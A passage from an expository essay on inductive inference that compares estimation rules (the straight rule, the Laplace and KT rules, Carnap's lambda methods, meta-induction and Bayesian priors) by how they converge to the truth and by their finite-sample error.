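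Nielsen and Wofsey turned this into a general test. Given a record and a continuation of it that has a limit, let E be the largest error that the rule makes from that record onwards. Changing the estimate at that record would not slow the rule on that continuation, provided the new estimate's error is at most E. The test is to find the estimates that meet this condition on every continuation that has a limit. In the example, after one tail, these are all the numbers from 0 to 0.5. A rule is rigid if, at every record, the only such estimate is the one it already gives. Their first theorem states that a convergent rule is speed-optimal if and only if it is rigid.

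The straight rule passes the test. After 7 heads in ten tosses it gives 0.7. If only tails follow, the estimates fall steadily from 0.7 to a limit of 0, so the largest error is 0.7, and any number from 0 to 0.7 could replace the current estimate without increasing that error. If only heads follow, the limit is 1 and the possible replacements run from 0.7 to 1. Only 0.7 is in both ranges. The argument requires only that the estimates converge and move steadily in the right direction, so it applies to every monotonic convergent rule. All the add-constant rules are monotonic, whatever their pseudo-counts, and are therefore speed-optimal.

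The second theorem answers Juhl's question. A list of estimates for finitely many records agrees with some speed-optimal convergent rule if and only if the list is dynamically coherent. If the list covers every record up to some length, this means that each estimate before the last toss lies between the two estimates that could follow it, one after a head and one after a tail. If the list has gaps, the condition applies only at records after which another listed estimate is certain to come, and the estimate must lie within the range of the possible next ones. For example, a list is dynamically incoherent if it gives 0.5 for a record and 0.6 after the next toss, whether that toss lands heads or tails.

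A Bayesian meets this condition automatically, since the current estimate is an average of the possible next ones. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the Laplace rule gives 8/12. Its next estimate will be 9/13 after heads or 8/13 after tails, and weighting these by their current probabilities, 8/12 and 4/12, gives 8/12 again. This holds for any prior, so coherence does not favor one prior over another.

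Nielsen and Wofsey conclude that the well-known objection to Reichenbach can be resisted. They are right about its literal form, since some finite lists of answers now fail. The million-trial rule also fails. If 20% of the first million outcomes are successes, the rule's estimate at that point is 0.9, but its next estimate will be about 0.2 whatever the next outcome is.

The repair is easy, though, and does not make the rule any better. The rule's estimates before the millionth are coherent because they are all 0.9. The repaired rule keeps them, and after the millionth trial it discards the record and applies the add-constant rule with a=0.9 and b=0.1 to the later outcomes only. Nielsen and Wofsey use this construction in their proof to extend a coherent list. The repaired rule is monotonic and converges, so it is speed-optimal, yet it gives 0.9 for a million trials regardless of their outcomes.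 An ordinary add-constant rule can do nearly the same. With pseudo-counts of nine billion and one billion, the estimate after a million trials is 0.900 to three decimal places, even if every trial failed.

Coherence does not require a rule to learn in the right direction. Swapping the counts in the Laplace rule makes the estimate for heads the number of tails plus one, divided by n+2. After nine heads in ten tosses, the estimate is 2/12. Another head lowers it to 2/13 and a tail raises it to 3/13, so 2/12 lies between them, as coherence requires. Someone could follow this backwards rule for a million tosses and then switch to one that converges at the optimal speed.

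The theorem restricts only how successive estimates fit together. If a person announces just one estimate, after ten tosses, any assignment of estimates to the 1,024 possible records is coherent, however poorly the estimates fit the data, because no ten-toss record is a continuation of another.

Speed-optimality implies coherence for a complete rule too, but Nielsen and Wofsey leave open whether every convergent rule that is coherent throughout is speed-optimal.

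### The raven problem

Lin gets a much stronger result for a different kind of question. The result belongs to the tradition of formal learning theory, which grew out of work by Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s and studies when a method is guaranteed to settle on the right answer to a question. Suppose that instead of estimating a frequency, an observer wants to know whether all ravens are black. The observer looks at ravens one at a time, and after each one may answer yes, answer no or suspend judgment. Lin assumes that if some raven is not black, the observer would eventually come across one.

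The best guarantee would be uniform convergence, where the answer is certain to be right after n observations, with n fixed in advance. No method can guarantee this for the question of whether all ravens are black. After n black ravens, the answer yes is wrong if raven n+1 is white, and any other answer fails if all ravens are black. Pointwise convergence is possible, because an observer who answers yes until a non-black raven appears, and no from then on, will settle on the truth in every case, although nobody can say when. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) borrows William James's phrase that "no bell tolls" when inquiry has found the right answer.

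Pointwise convergence alone allows an observer to answer no through the first hundred black ravens, out of perversity, and yes from the hundred-and-first on. Carnap's objection exploits this weakness. Lin therefore also requires stability, meaning that once the observer has the true answer, further evidence must never lead the observer to drop it. Ordinary induction is both convergent and stable, but counterinduction, which here means answering no after seeing only black ravens, cannot be both.

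1. Suppose the observer answers no after n ravens, all black.
2. If all ravens are in fact black, convergence requires a switch to yes at some later point, say after N black ravens.
3. Now suppose instead that the first N ravens are black and the next is white. Up to raven N, the record is the same, so the answers are too.
4. In that case the true answer is no. The observer had it after n ravens and had dropped it by raven N, which violates stability.

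The argument works for any n, including n=1, so the two conditions on the whole course of inquiry rule out a particular answer even after the first observation. According to Lin, stability links early answers to late ones, so a requirement on the late answers also constrains the early ones. Similarly, someone who must drive, and may not both drink and drive, must not drink.

Stability still allows the observer to suspend judgment for the first million ravens. *Means-Ends Epistemology* (Schulte 2001) gives a criterion that forbids this. A method that is sure to find the truth is data-minimal if no other such method settles on the truth at least as soon in every case and sooner in some. This is Juhl's idea applied to exact answers. Waiting is not data-minimal, because an observer who answers yes immediately settles sooner if all ravens are black and no later if some are not.

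Schulte's own problem has the same structure. A physicist runs experiment after experiment to find out whether a certain particle exists, assuming that if it does, some experiment will detect it. Someone who starts by answering that it does not exist will have to retract at most once. Someone who starts by answering that it exists may have to retract twice, first after too many experiments fail and again if a better one succeeds. Schulte proves that denying the particle exists until an experiment detects it is the only method that is sure to find the truth, is data-minimal and has the smallest possible worst-case number of retractions.

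It matters that we compare retractions by the worst case, because comparing them case by case, as we do for speed, would always favor waiting. Running one more experiment before giving up on the particle might avoid a retraction and does no harm in the long run, but the same is true after every further experiment. Someone who kept reasoning this way would never give up on a particle that does not exist. Speed and steadiness conflict, and the result depends on how we decide to combine them.

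The same criteria handle "grue" without excluding the word. Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or they are green up to some date and blue from then on, with every date allowed. Schulte shows that the only method meeting all three criteria is to project green until a blue emerald turns up. Speakers who use "grue" as a basic word would reach the same verdict, since the argument depends on the number of retractions and not on which words are natural. The verdict does depend on which sequences are possible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that with some other sets of possibilities, the analysis favours projecting grue from a sample of green emeralds.

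### From ravens to coins

Lin generalises the raven result into a principle called achievabilist convergentism. Different senses of "converging to the truth" form a hierarchy of standards, and a justified method must meet the highest standard achievable in the problem at hand. For the raven problem, that standard is convergence with stability. For a coin, the required standard likewise depends on what is achievable.

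Lin (2024), in *Unified Inductive Logic*, considers three standards of convergence. The highest requires a guarantee that the method eventually gives exactly the true answer. The middle one requires only a high chance of exactly the true answer, and the lowest requires only a high chance of an answer close to the truth. In the raven problem, a method can meet the highest standard.

No method for deciding whether a coin is fair can guarantee the right answer, even with endless tosses, because a fair coin and a biased coin could both produce the same endless sequence, however unlikely that is. But a method can have a high chance of being right. For example, it can call the coin fair when the observed frequency of heads after n tosses is within 1/n^(1/4) of 0.5. After 10,000 tosses that margin is 0.1, and by Chebyshev's inequality a fair coin passes with a probability of at least 0.9975. The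 chance that a biased coin fails approaches 1 as the tosses continue, however slight the bias, because the margin eventually becomes smaller than the bias.

A rule for estimating the bias itself can meet only the lowest of the three standards, a high chance of a close answer. There are countably many finite records and uncountably many numbers between 0 and 1, so every rule has some biases that it never gives as an estimate. If the coin has one of those biases, the rule has no chance of being exactly right. The straight rule meets the lowest standard, by the law of large numbers. But this standard is just consistency, the property we started with, and the million-trial rule has it too.

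By the principle, we should adopt stricter standards where they are achievable, and uniform convergence is achievable for the coin. But the million-trial rule meets that standard too. Lin mentions rates of convergence as another possible standard without working them out for the coin. They would not exclude the rule either, because after the millionth trial its squared error shrinks as fast as the straight rule's. Like convergence, a rate that only has to hold eventually places no constraint on any finite number of early trials. To exclude the rule, we could require that the average squared error be at most 1/(4n) at every n, a bound that the straight rule and the Laplace rule both satisfy. But that requirement would concern finite samples and need not mention the limit.

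Stability is hard to apply to estimating a probability. After a head and a tail, the straight rule gives 0.5, which is exactly right for a fair coin, but the next toss is certain to change the estimate. We could ask instead that the chance of a nearly correct estimate never fall as the record grows. The straight rule breaks this requirement as well. For a fair coin, the chance that the observed frequency is within 0.1 of the truth is 0.656 after ten tosses and 0.451 after eleven, because ten tosses allow three frequencies in that range and eleven allow only two. Lin reports that Konstantin Genin has developed a looser version of the requirement for testing statistical hypotheses, in which the chance of finding the truth may drop, but not by much. The size of the permitted drop would again need a separate decision.

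Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, proposes Bayes's theorem as a different link between late and early estimates. A Bayesian's later probabilities follow from the prior and the evidence, so a requirement on the later ones is also a requirement on the prior. In the raven problem, suppose someone gives probability 0.5 to all ravens being black and spreads the other 0.5 evenly over the infinitely many places where the first non-black raven might appear. Each place then gets a probability of zero. Each black raven observed rules out one of these places, but this removes no probability, so the probability that all ravens are black stays at 0.5 however many black ravens are seen. Requiring convergence therefore excludes this prior before anyone has seen a raven.

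The requirement of convergence is very strong for some statistical problems. Lin cites a theorem of Persi Diaconis and David Freedman that applies when the unknown is a curve that may have any shape. It concerns priors that sort curves by complexity and are even within each level. For such a prior to converge, its probabilities must fall extremely fast as complexity increases, which amounts to a form of Ockham's razor.

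For a coin, the requirement, which Freedman proposed in 1963, excludes few priors. It rules out those that give no weight to some range of biases, but every Beta prior satisfies it, even one with pseudo-counts of nine billion and one billion, whose estimates stay almost exactly 0.9 for a million trials. The requirement works well where most priors fail to converge, which is not the case for a single unknown chance.

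Lin also disputes the old complaint that we are all dead in the long run. The complaint rests on the assumption that convergence matters as a future benefit, and Lin blames convergentists for encouraging this reading with words such as "pragmatic" and "means-ends", the term in Schulte's title. On Lin's view, an enormous sample is a thought experiment, like the brain in a vat. We ask what someone with that much evidence ought to believe, so nobody has to live long enough to collect it. This is a fair reply to the complaint, but it does not help someone choose between two priors that give the same answer for an enormous sample. Lin says explicitly that without a rate of convergence, it is a mistake to conclude that an estimate is already close at the sample size we have.

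### A bound at every finite time

Schurz does not consider limits. In his prediction game, a finite number m of methods each predict the next event in every round with a number between 0 and 1. The meta-inductivist sees their predictions and past results before making its own prediction. The loss for each prediction lies between 0 and 1 and must be convex, which means that the loss of an average of two predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error meets both conditions. A method's success rate after n rounds is 1 minus its average loss.

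Copying whichever method has done best so far can do worse than every method being copied. Suppose one method always predicts heads, another always predicts tails, and the imitator chooses heads when they are tied. If the tosses alternate, starting with tails, the imitator first predicts heads and is wrong. The tails method now leads, so the imitator predicts tails and is wrong again. The methods are then tied and the cycle repeats, so the imitator is always wrong even though each method is right half the time.

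Schurz's meta-inductivist instead predicts a weighted average. A method whose scores so far add up to S gets a weight proportional to

exp(S · √(8 ln m / (n+1))).

In the example, the two weights become more and more nearly equal, so the prediction settles towards 0.5 and the success rate no longer collapses. The general theorem, which rests on results from machine learning, is that after any number of rounds n,

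success rate ≥ best method's success rate − 1.78 · √(ln m / n).

The shortfall is known as regret. The table gives the largest regret that the theorem allows.

| Methods in the pool | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.469 | 0.148 | 0.015 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.854 | 0.270 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | no guarantee | 0.468 | 0.047 | 0.005 |

The theorem makes assumptions about the pool of methods but none about the events. The events need not have a limiting frequency or come from a source with a fixed chance, and an adversary may choose them. The pool may even include a clairvoyant. Putnam had shown that for any method there is a sequence on which it fails and another method succeeds, so no method can be best against every possible rival. Schurz avoids this problem by comparing the meta-inductivist only with methods whose predictions are accessible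 to it. The pool must be finite, although Schurz has extended the result to pools that grow more slowly than exponentially.

Reichenbach's practical limits fit into the same scheme. We can divide a sequence into blocks of, say, 100 outcomes and predict the frequency in the next block. Since the theorem allows any sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, the same bound applies to these frequencies. It gives Reichenbach a guarantee he lacked, one that we can check at a stated time.

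The bound also deals with the million-trial rule, which none of the stricter kinds of convergence did satisfactorily. Suppose the pool contains this rule, the straight rule, the Laplace rule and the add-constant rule with a=b=50, and that 20% of outcomes are again successes throughout. With squared error, the million-trial rule's average loss is 0.65 and the straight rule's is about 0.16. After 100,000 trials, the meta-inductivist's average loss is at most 0.007 above that of the best method in the pool. The million-trial rule alone would not improve for another 900,000 trials.

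But the theorem doesn't help in choosing between the straight rule and the Laplace rule, because the differences that matter on small records are smaller than the regret it allows. For a fair coin, the Laplace rule's expected advantage over the first hundred tosses is less than 0.01 a toss, while the theorem allows a regret of 0.148 at that point.

The user also chooses the loss function. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Under squared error, always predicting 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.21 and always predicting 1 gives 0.30, so reporting the probability is better. Under absolute error, which is also convex, the losses are 0.42 and 0.30, so always predicting 1 is better. The theorem holds for both loss functions, so a meta-inductivist who follows it under absolute error is led away from estimating the probability.

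The theorem also does not specify which methods belong in the pool. If all of them are bad, it guarantees only that the meta-inductivist will do about as well as the best of these bad methods. A pool containing only the million-trial rule and a few rules like it satisfies every assumption of the theorem.

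## How the prior sets the speed of convergence

An exact formula gives the expected squared error of an add-constant rule in terms of the pseudo-counts a and b, the number of tosses n and the true probability p. The formula shows why none of the stricter kinds of convergence separated the straight rule from the KT and Laplace rules. It also shows how long a bad prior keeps making the estimates worse, which cannot be learned from a guarantee of convergence alone.

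### Bias and variance

The number of heads, k, has mean np and variance np(1−p). The add-constant rule adds a to k and divides by n+a+b, so its estimates have mean (np+a)/(n+a+b) and variance np(1−p)/(n+a+b)². Subtracting p from the mean gives the bias:

(np+a)/(n+a+b) − p = [a − (a+b)p]/(n+a+b).

Risk is variance plus squared bias, which comes to

[np(1−p) + (a − (a+b)p)²]/(n+a+b)².

The first term in the numerator comes from random variation in the tosses and the second from the prior. Nielsen and Wofsey describe the add-constant rules as biased straight rules, and the second term is the error from that bias. But the larger denominator reduces the variance.

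It helps to write t for the total pseudo-count a+b and m for the prior mean a/(a+b). The bias is then t(m−p)/(n+t), and for large n the risk is

p(1−p)/n + [t²(m−p)² − 2t·p(1−p)]/n² + smaller terms.

The leading term contains neither t nor m, so for any p strictly between 0 and 1, every add-constant rule with fixed pseudo-counts has the same risk as the straight rule to leading order. The prior first appears in the second term, which is smaller by a factor of n. The table shows the risk of three rules at three sample sizes.

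| True probability | Tosses | Straight rule | KT rule | Laplace rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.0250 | 0.0207 | 0.0174 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.00250 | 0.00245 | 0.00240 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.000250 | 0.000250 | 0.000249 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.0090 | 0.0088 | 0.0107 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.000900 | 0.000898 | 0.000927 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.0000900 | 0.0000900 | 0.0000903 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0028 | 0.0074 |
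| 0.01 | 100 | 0.000099 | 0.000121 | 0.000187 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.0000099 | 0.0000101 | 0.0000108 |

For a fair coin, the Laplace rule's risk is 31% below the straight rule's after ten tosses and 0.4% below it after a thousand. The straight rule needs about 1,004 tosses to match the Laplace rule's risk after a thousand.

The rules take longer to agree about rare events. With p = 0.01, the Laplace rule's risk is more than seven times the straight rule's after ten tosses and still nearly twice it after a hundred. For small p, the Laplace rule's squared bias is close to 1/(n+2)² and its variance is close to np/(n+2)², so the two are equal when n is about 1/p. For a one-in-a-million probability, the Laplace rule needs about a million trials before chance contributes more to its error than the prior does.

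Comparing the risk formula with p(1−p)/n shows when an add-constant rule beats the straight rule. It does so if

(m−p)² < p(1−p) · (2/t + 1/n).

As n grows, the 1/n term goes to zero and the 2/t term remains. The Laplace rule, with t = 2, therefore has lower risk than the straight rule at every sample size if p is between about 0.146 and 0.854, and the KT rule does if p is between about 0.092 and 0.908. Outside those ranges, the straight rule eventually has lower risk. Within them, the advantage of the Laplace and KT rules shrinks towards zero as a fraction of the risk.

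### A confident prior that is wrong

Suppose someone has seen 90 heads in 100 tosses of what looks like the same coin, and so adopts a Beta(90,10) prior. The prior mean is 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.03. In fact the coin has p = 0.1. The bias is

(90 − 100 × 0.1)/(n+100) = 80/(n+100).

This is 0.73 after ten tosses and 0.4 after a hundred. It falls to 0.05 after 1,500 tosses and to 0.01 after 7,900.

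A typical record of 100 tosses contains ten heads, and the rule then gives (10+90)/200 = 0.5. A coin with that probability would produce ten or fewer heads in less than one in 10^16 such records. Somebody looking at the record would conclude that the prior was wrong for this coin, but the rule cannot discard the prior because it only averages it with the data.

Comparing the rule with the straight rule shows that the prior does damage for far longer than the bias figures alone suggest. After 1,500 tosses the bias is 0.05, while the straight rule's typical error (the square root of its risk) is under 0.008. The bias stays above the straight rule's typical error until about 71,000 tosses, when the rule's risk is still twice the straight rule's. The risk comes within 10% of the straight rule's only after about 709,000 tosses. The leading term p(1−p)/n is the same for this prior as for all the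 others, but it describes the rule's error poorly for the first several hundred thousand tosses.

The same prior greatly reduces risk if it is right. With p = 0.9, its risk after ten tosses is 0.000074, which the straight rule takes 1,210 tosses to reach.

### How many tosses a guess is worth

For a given prior mean m, some total pseudo-count must be best. In terms of t, the risk is [n·p(1−p) + t²(m−p)²]/(n+t)². Its derivative with respect to t has the same sign as t(m−p)² − p(1−p), so the risk falls until

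t = p(1−p)/(m−p)²

and rises afterwards. The sample size n has cancelled, so the best total is the same for ten tosses as for ten thousand. Putting this t back into the formula reduces the risk to p(1−p)/(n+t), which is what the straight rule would achieve with t extra tosses.

The best t is the number of tosses the guess m is worth, because at that t the straight rule's risk, p(1−p)/t, equals (m−p)², the squared error of always answering m. A guess of 0.5 for a coin with p = 0.55 is worth 0.2475/0.0025 = 99 tosses. The guess of 0.9 for a coin with p = 0.1 is worth 0.09/0.64, or about a seventh of a toss, but the Beta(90,10) prior gives it the weight of 100 tosses.

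If p = 0.55, someone who always guesses 0.5 has a squared error of 0.0025. The straight rule's expected squared error is larger than that for the first 98 tosses, equal to it at the 99th and smaller from then on. If p = 0.501, the fixed guess has the smaller expected squared error for almost 250,000 tosses. By this measure, the straight rule's convergence doesn't help anyone who will see fewer than 99 tosses of the coin with p = 0.55.

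An add-constant rule can beat both the straight rule and the fixed guess. At 99 tosses of the first coin, the rule with a = b = 49.5 has a risk of 0.00125, half that of either. By the inequality above, a rule whose total t is up to twice the best one does at least as well as the straight rule at every sample size. But the best total depends on p, which the rule is supposed to estimate.

Estimators that ignore the data can also do well in harder problems. *Needles and Straw in a Haystack* (2012) deals with estimating many unknown quantities, nearly all zero, each observed with noise. If s of the n quantities are not zero, and the sum of their squares is at most of the order of s·log(n/s), then estimating every quantity as zero gives a squared error of the same order as the smallest worst-case error any method can achieve.

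### Carnap's optimum

Carnap reached the formula for the best total in *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), seven years after objecting to Reichenbach that convergence admits too many rules. He had by then arranged the rules on a scale. With κ kinds of thing, the method with parameter λ estimates the frequency of one kind as

(number of that kind observed + λ/κ)/(number observed + λ).

For two kinds, this is the add-constant rule with a = b = λ/2, so λ is the total pseudo-count. At λ = 0 it is the straight rule, and as λ goes to infinity it approaches the fixed guess 1/κ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes the purpose of λ as setting how fast the probability should approach the observed frequency.

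To compare methods without presupposing one of them, Carnap imagined a complete description of the world and calculated each method's average squared error in it. Holm (2009), in *Constructive Perspectives on Inductive Logic*, goes through the derivation, which uses the same split into bias and variance as above. Averaged over all kinds, the error is smallest when

λ = (1 − R)/(R − 1/κ),

where R is the sum of the squares of the kinds' true frequencies. With two kinds this reduces to p(1−p)/(p−0.5)². R measures how orderly the world is. If three kinds have frequencies 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the best λ is about 1, and if they have frequencies 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it is 99. A world where everything is of one kind calls for the straight rule, which is right there from the first observation. One where every kind is equally common calls for a rule that never learns.

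Carnap worked out an example with two kinds, a true frequency of 0.3 and ten observations. The best λ is 0.21/0.04 = 5.25, which gives a risk of 0.0138, compared with 0.0210 for the straight rule. He used such cases to argue against the many statisticians who preferred the straight rule because it is unbiased or because it makes the data most likely. He held that neither was a good reason, since a biased rule can be closer to the truth on average. He was right, as the table above also shows.

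Carnap also thought he could beat the straight rule without knowing the true frequencies, provided the universe is finite and contains at least two things of different kinds. He took the most common kind in the sample and imagined that practically everything not yet observed belonged to it. The real world cannot be more orderly than that, so the best λ for the imagined world is no larger than the best λ for the real one. Error keeps falling as λ rises from 0 to the real world's best value, so the imagined world's λ must do better than λ = 0, which is the straight rule.

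The proof is sound, but the improvement is tiny. Suppose the universe contains a million things of two kinds, and a sample of ten includes three of the rarer kind. The imagined world has three such things in a million, which makes λ about 0.000012 and lowers the expected squared error by about two parts in a million. In a universe without a known size, the argument gives no positive λ at all, because p may be arbitrarily close to 0.

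As Holm points out, the main limitation of Carnap's optimum is that nobody can calculate it without knowing the frequencies in the whole universe, and Carnap knew this. Holm instead uses the sample frequencies and revises λ as the sample grows, a procedure close to one Theo Kuipers discussed in 1986. After seven heads in ten tosses, the rule sets λ to 5.25 and estimates the probability of heads as 9.625/15.25, or 0.631.

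On small samples, estimating λ can increase the risk. For ten tosses with p = 0.7, Holm's rule has a risk of 0.0216, slightly worse than the straight rule's 0.0210 and much worse than the Laplace rule's 0.0157. For a fair coin, its risk is 0.0134, better than the Laplace rule's 0.0174. After ten heads in ten tosses, it sets λ to 0 and gives heads a probability of 1, as the straight rule does. Holm allows for a minimum sample size before the revisions start, which avoids some of these problems, but someone then has to choose the starting λ and the minimum.

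Another way out is to use each method to estimate how accurate all the methods are. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis compared this to consulting consumer magazines about which consumer magazine to trust. He called a method immodest if, by its own estimates, it is at least as accurate as any rival. Anyone who trusted a method that fails this test should switch to a method that is more accurate by those estimates. Lewis calculated that for any sample exactly one value of λ passes. For an empty sample, or one where everything is alike, that value is 0, so someone who had seen a single red ball would have to be certain that the next one was red. Lewis thought this plainly unreasonable and concluded that one of the assumptions had to go, perhaps the measure of accuracy.

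Spielman (1972), in *Lewis on immodest inductive models*, replied that Lewis had made a conceptual error in setting up the equations. According to Holm, Spielman found that every λ-method is immodest, and Paul Horwich later claimed to prove the same without approximations. This is easy to check for an endless sequence of coin tosses before any data arrive. Under a given prior, the best total (λ) is the mean of p(1−p) divided by the mean of (p−0.5)². Under the Laplace rule's flat prior these means are 1/6 and 1/12, so the best total is 2, the total that rule uses. Under the KT rule's prior both are 1/8, so the best total is 1, which is again the total the rule uses. Each rule is best under its own prior, so that result is no reason to pick it.

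In 1952, Carnap treated the choice of λ as practical, like choosing a saw or a car, which people replace when they find one that serves them better. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that he later preferred to choose λ in advance, on theoretical grounds. It also quotes his earlier remark that no method is inferior to another "in every conceivable world". Each method does better than the other in some worlds, and the formula for the best λ shows which ones.

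### A prior that slows the rate itself

So far the prior has changed how soon the ordinary rate of convergence sets in. Some priors change the rate. Suppose someone is convinced that no coin is quite fair, and holds a prior whose density near 0.5 is proportional to

exp(−1/|p − 0.5|).

The density is zero at 0.5 and positive everywhere around it. At p = 0.51 it is only exp(−100), about 4 × 10^−44 in the same units. Every interval around 0.5 still has positive probability, so the estimate converges if the coin is fair.

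To see how fast, write x for the distance |p − 0.5| and suppose that exactly half of n tosses have landed heads. Compared with a fair coin, a coin at distance x makes this record less likely by a factor of (1 − 4x²)^(n/2), which for small x is close to exp(−2nx²). Multiplying by the prior gives a posterior density proportional to

exp(−1/x − 2nx²).

The prior pushes x away from zero and the data push it towards zero. The density peaks where the two forces balance. Setting the derivative of 1/x + 2nx² to zero gives 1/x² = 4nx, so

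x = (4n)^(−1/3).

For n = 1,000 this is 0.063, so the posterior has one peak near 0.437 and another near 0.563. If exactly 500 tosses landed heads, the two peaks would average out to an estimate of 0.5, which would be right by luck. A more typical record has about 16 heads too many or too few. With 516 heads, the likelihood is more than 3,000 times higher at the upper peak than at the lower, and the estimate is about 0.57, although the observed frequency is 0.516. Over all records, the typical error is about 0.063, against 0.016 for the straight rule.

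The slow prior falls further behind the straight rule as the number of tosses grows. On a fair coin, the straight rule's typical error after n tosses is 1/(2√n), so it needs 2,500 tosses to reach an error of 0.01 and 250,000 to reach 0.001. The slow prior needs about 250,000 tosses to reach 0.01 and 250 million to reach 0.001. The ratio of a prior's risk to the straight rule's goes to 1 for any ordinary prior, but for the slow prior it grows without limit, even though the estimate still converges.

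Replacing 1/|p − 0.5| in the exponent with 1/|p − 0.5|^r, where r > 1, makes convergence even slower. The same balancing gives x = (r/4n)^(1/(r+2)). With r = 4, the estimate for a fair coin is still off by about 0.1 after a million tosses. A large enough r makes convergence as slow as we like, and the rule remains consistent.

Nobody would choose such a prior for a coin, but in problems with many unknowns, a prior can unintentionally give the region around the truth too little probability for the data to make up for it. *Needles and Straw in a Haystack* studies priors that treat the unknowns as independent and have tails that fall off as fast as a normal distribution's, which is a conventional choice. If the true values are large, such a prior pulls the estimates towards zero so strongly that the posterior gives almost no probability to a region around the truth, even one whose radius is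 a small fixed fraction of the truth's size.

### Why ordinary priors wash out

*Convergence rates of posterior distributions for noniid observations* (2007) gives a condition that rules out the slow prior. The prior density must stay above some positive number in a neighbourhood of the true value, and below some fixed number everywhere. For a regular problem with one unknown, such as a coin with p strictly between 0 and 1, the posterior then converges to the true value at the rate n^(−1/2). Among values near 0.5, the slow prior violates the lower bound only when the true value is exactly 0.5, so the posterior still converges at the ordinary rate for a coin with p = 0.6.

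The general result behind this is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. For the coin, it implies that if p is strictly between 0 and 1, and the prior density is continuous and positive at p, then the posterior comes to match a normal distribution centred on the observed frequency f, with variance f(1−f)/n. The match is in total variation, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any set of values goes to zero as n grows. The normal distribution does not depend on the prior, so two people who start with different priors of this kind come to agree on the probability of every claim about p, as well as on their best estimate of it.

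This is why statisticians say that the data swamp the prior. The theorem applies to the Beta(90,10) prior, which is continuous and positive at 0.1. But after 1,500 tosses of that coin, the theorem's normal distribution is centred near 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.008, while the actual posterior is centred near 0.15, more than six standard deviations away. Relying on the theorem at 1,500 tosses therefore means assuming that the prior was not too far wrong.

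A prior that gives no probability to a region around the truth is worse than the slow prior, because its estimate never converges to the truth. The theorem also fails when p is 0 or 1. If p = 0, every toss lands tails, and the Laplace rule gives 1/(n+2) while the KT rule gives 0.5/(n+1). Both estimates go to zero, but the first stays about twice the second however long the record gets. The prior also keeps its influence when the data cannot distinguish two hypotheses. Martin and colleagues adapt an example of Karl Popper's in which all swans are white under one hypothesis, while under the other they are white in Raleigh and black everywhere else. If all the observations come from Raleigh, the ratio between the probabilities of the two hypotheses stays at its prior value.

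Outside textbook problems, the most important assumption is that only a fixed, finite number of quantities are unknown. Statisticians measure the speed of learning by the contraction rate, which is how fast a ball around the truth can shrink while still containing nearly all of the posterior probability. With a fixed number of unknowns, every prior density that meets the condition above gives the same rate. When the unknown is an entire distribution that may have any shape, the prior completely determines the rate that the posterior can attain, according to *Bayes factor consistency* (2016). The best rate depends on how smooth the true distribution is, which nobody generally knows in advance.

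In *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning*, Goyal and Póczos (2026) consider learning a distribution over 19-dimensional data, assuming only that its density is smooth up to the second derivative. The best achievable worst-case error shrinks as n^(−2/23), so cutting it to a tenth takes more than 10^11 times as many samples. They then suppose that the true distribution was drawn from a known prior that concentrates on well-separated clusters. The average error then shrinks at nearly n^(−1/2), the rate for estimating a coin's bias, and the same improvement takes about a hundred times as many samples. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a worst case and the second is an average under a prior assumed to be exactly right. Goyal and Póczos acknowledge that in practice the true prior may not be known.

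## When the estimate converges to the wrong value or not at all

A Beta prior gives some probability to every interval of possible biases, so every add-constant rule eventually recovers from badly chosen pseudo-counts. Under some other priors, the estimate never recovers. Suppose someone thinks a coin is equally likely to have come from a machine that makes coins with a 0.4 chance of heads or from one that makes coins with a 0.6 chance, but the coin's true chance of heads is 0.9. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After nine heads in ten tosses, the odds are 1.5^8, or about 26 to 1. After 90 heads in 100, they are about 10^14 to 1, and the estimate is 0.6 to more than ten decimal places. The estimate can never rise above 0.6, because it is always a weighted average of 0.4 and 0.6.

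The posterior settles on 0.6 because 0.6 has a smaller KL divergence from the truth (0.226) than 0.4 does (0.551). Robert Berk analysed such cases in 1966. For independent, identical trials, the posterior generally concentrates on the available hypotheses with the smallest divergence, so if the prior were flat between 0.3 and 0.7 and zero elsewhere, the posterior would concentrate at 0.7.

If two hypotheses tie for closest to the truth, the estimate may never settle. For a fair coin, 0.4 and 0.6 are equally far off, and the odds between them depend only on the surplus of heads over tails, which keeps changing sign forever. After 10,000 tosses, the observer has about a 91% chance of giving odds of at least 129 to 1 in favor of one of these wrong values. Further tosses will eventually make the observer just as confident of the other.

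For a coin, the estimate converges to the true probability p if p is in the support of the prior, meaning that every interval around p, however narrow, has positive prior probability. David Freedman proved in 1963 that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for any process with finitely many possible outcomes, and Belot (2013) explains the result for philosophers in *Bayesian Orgulity*. The value p itself may have prior probability zero, as every single value does under a flat prior. If a prior gives positive probability to each fraction between 0 and 1 and none to the irrational numbers, the estimate still converges when p is 1/√2, because every interval around p contains fractions.

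The person with the two machines in mind could therefore keep 99.9% of the prior on 0.4 and 0.6 and spread the remaining 0.1% evenly over all biases. The estimate would be 0.87 after 45 heads in 50 tosses and 0.89 after 90 in 100.

### Sources without a fixed chance

In the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, where 1 stands for heads and 0 for tails, the straight rule converges to the limiting frequency of heads, 1/2, so it succeeds by Reichenbach's standard. But it is useless for forecasting the next outcome. After 100 outcomes it gives 1 a probability of 0.5, although the next outcome is certain to be 0. A better method applies the Laplace rule separately to the outcomes that follow a 0 and those that follow a 1. The 100th outcome is a 1, and all 49 earlier 1s were followed by a 0, so this method gives another 1 a probability of only 1/51.

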